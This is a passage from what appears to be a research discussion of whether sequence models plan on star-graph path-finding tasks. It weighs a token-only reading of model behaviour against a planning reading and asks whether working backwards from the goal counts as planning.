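Bachmann and Nagarajan's test with a random first point is the nearest existing result, but it changed the move instead of the goal. The links run only outwards, so a model on the wrong arm has no legal way back. Local continuation predicts that the model will follow that arm to the end, but a model with a better plan would have no other legal move.

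### Disagreements that would remain

Suppose a model follows the replaced plan on 95% of maps. A supporter of the token-only view could reply that the model still predicted each token from its context, which included the plan. This is true, but would be equally true of every other result in the table. If the supporter also accepts that the plan's meaning determined the route, the two sides disagree only about whether to call what the model did planning.

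People also disagree about whether working backwards counts as planning. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) uses "plan" for searching over the arms of a star graph, and treats following the links back from the goal as a much simpler solution. Classical planners also work backwards from goals, and nobody doubts that they plan. But on a star graph, the route back from the goal never reaches a fork, so a model can solve every graph without comparing two options. Someone who thinks planning requires comparison will not accept success on this task as planning. A graph with several routes of different lengths could show whether the model compares them, but not whether planning requires comparison.
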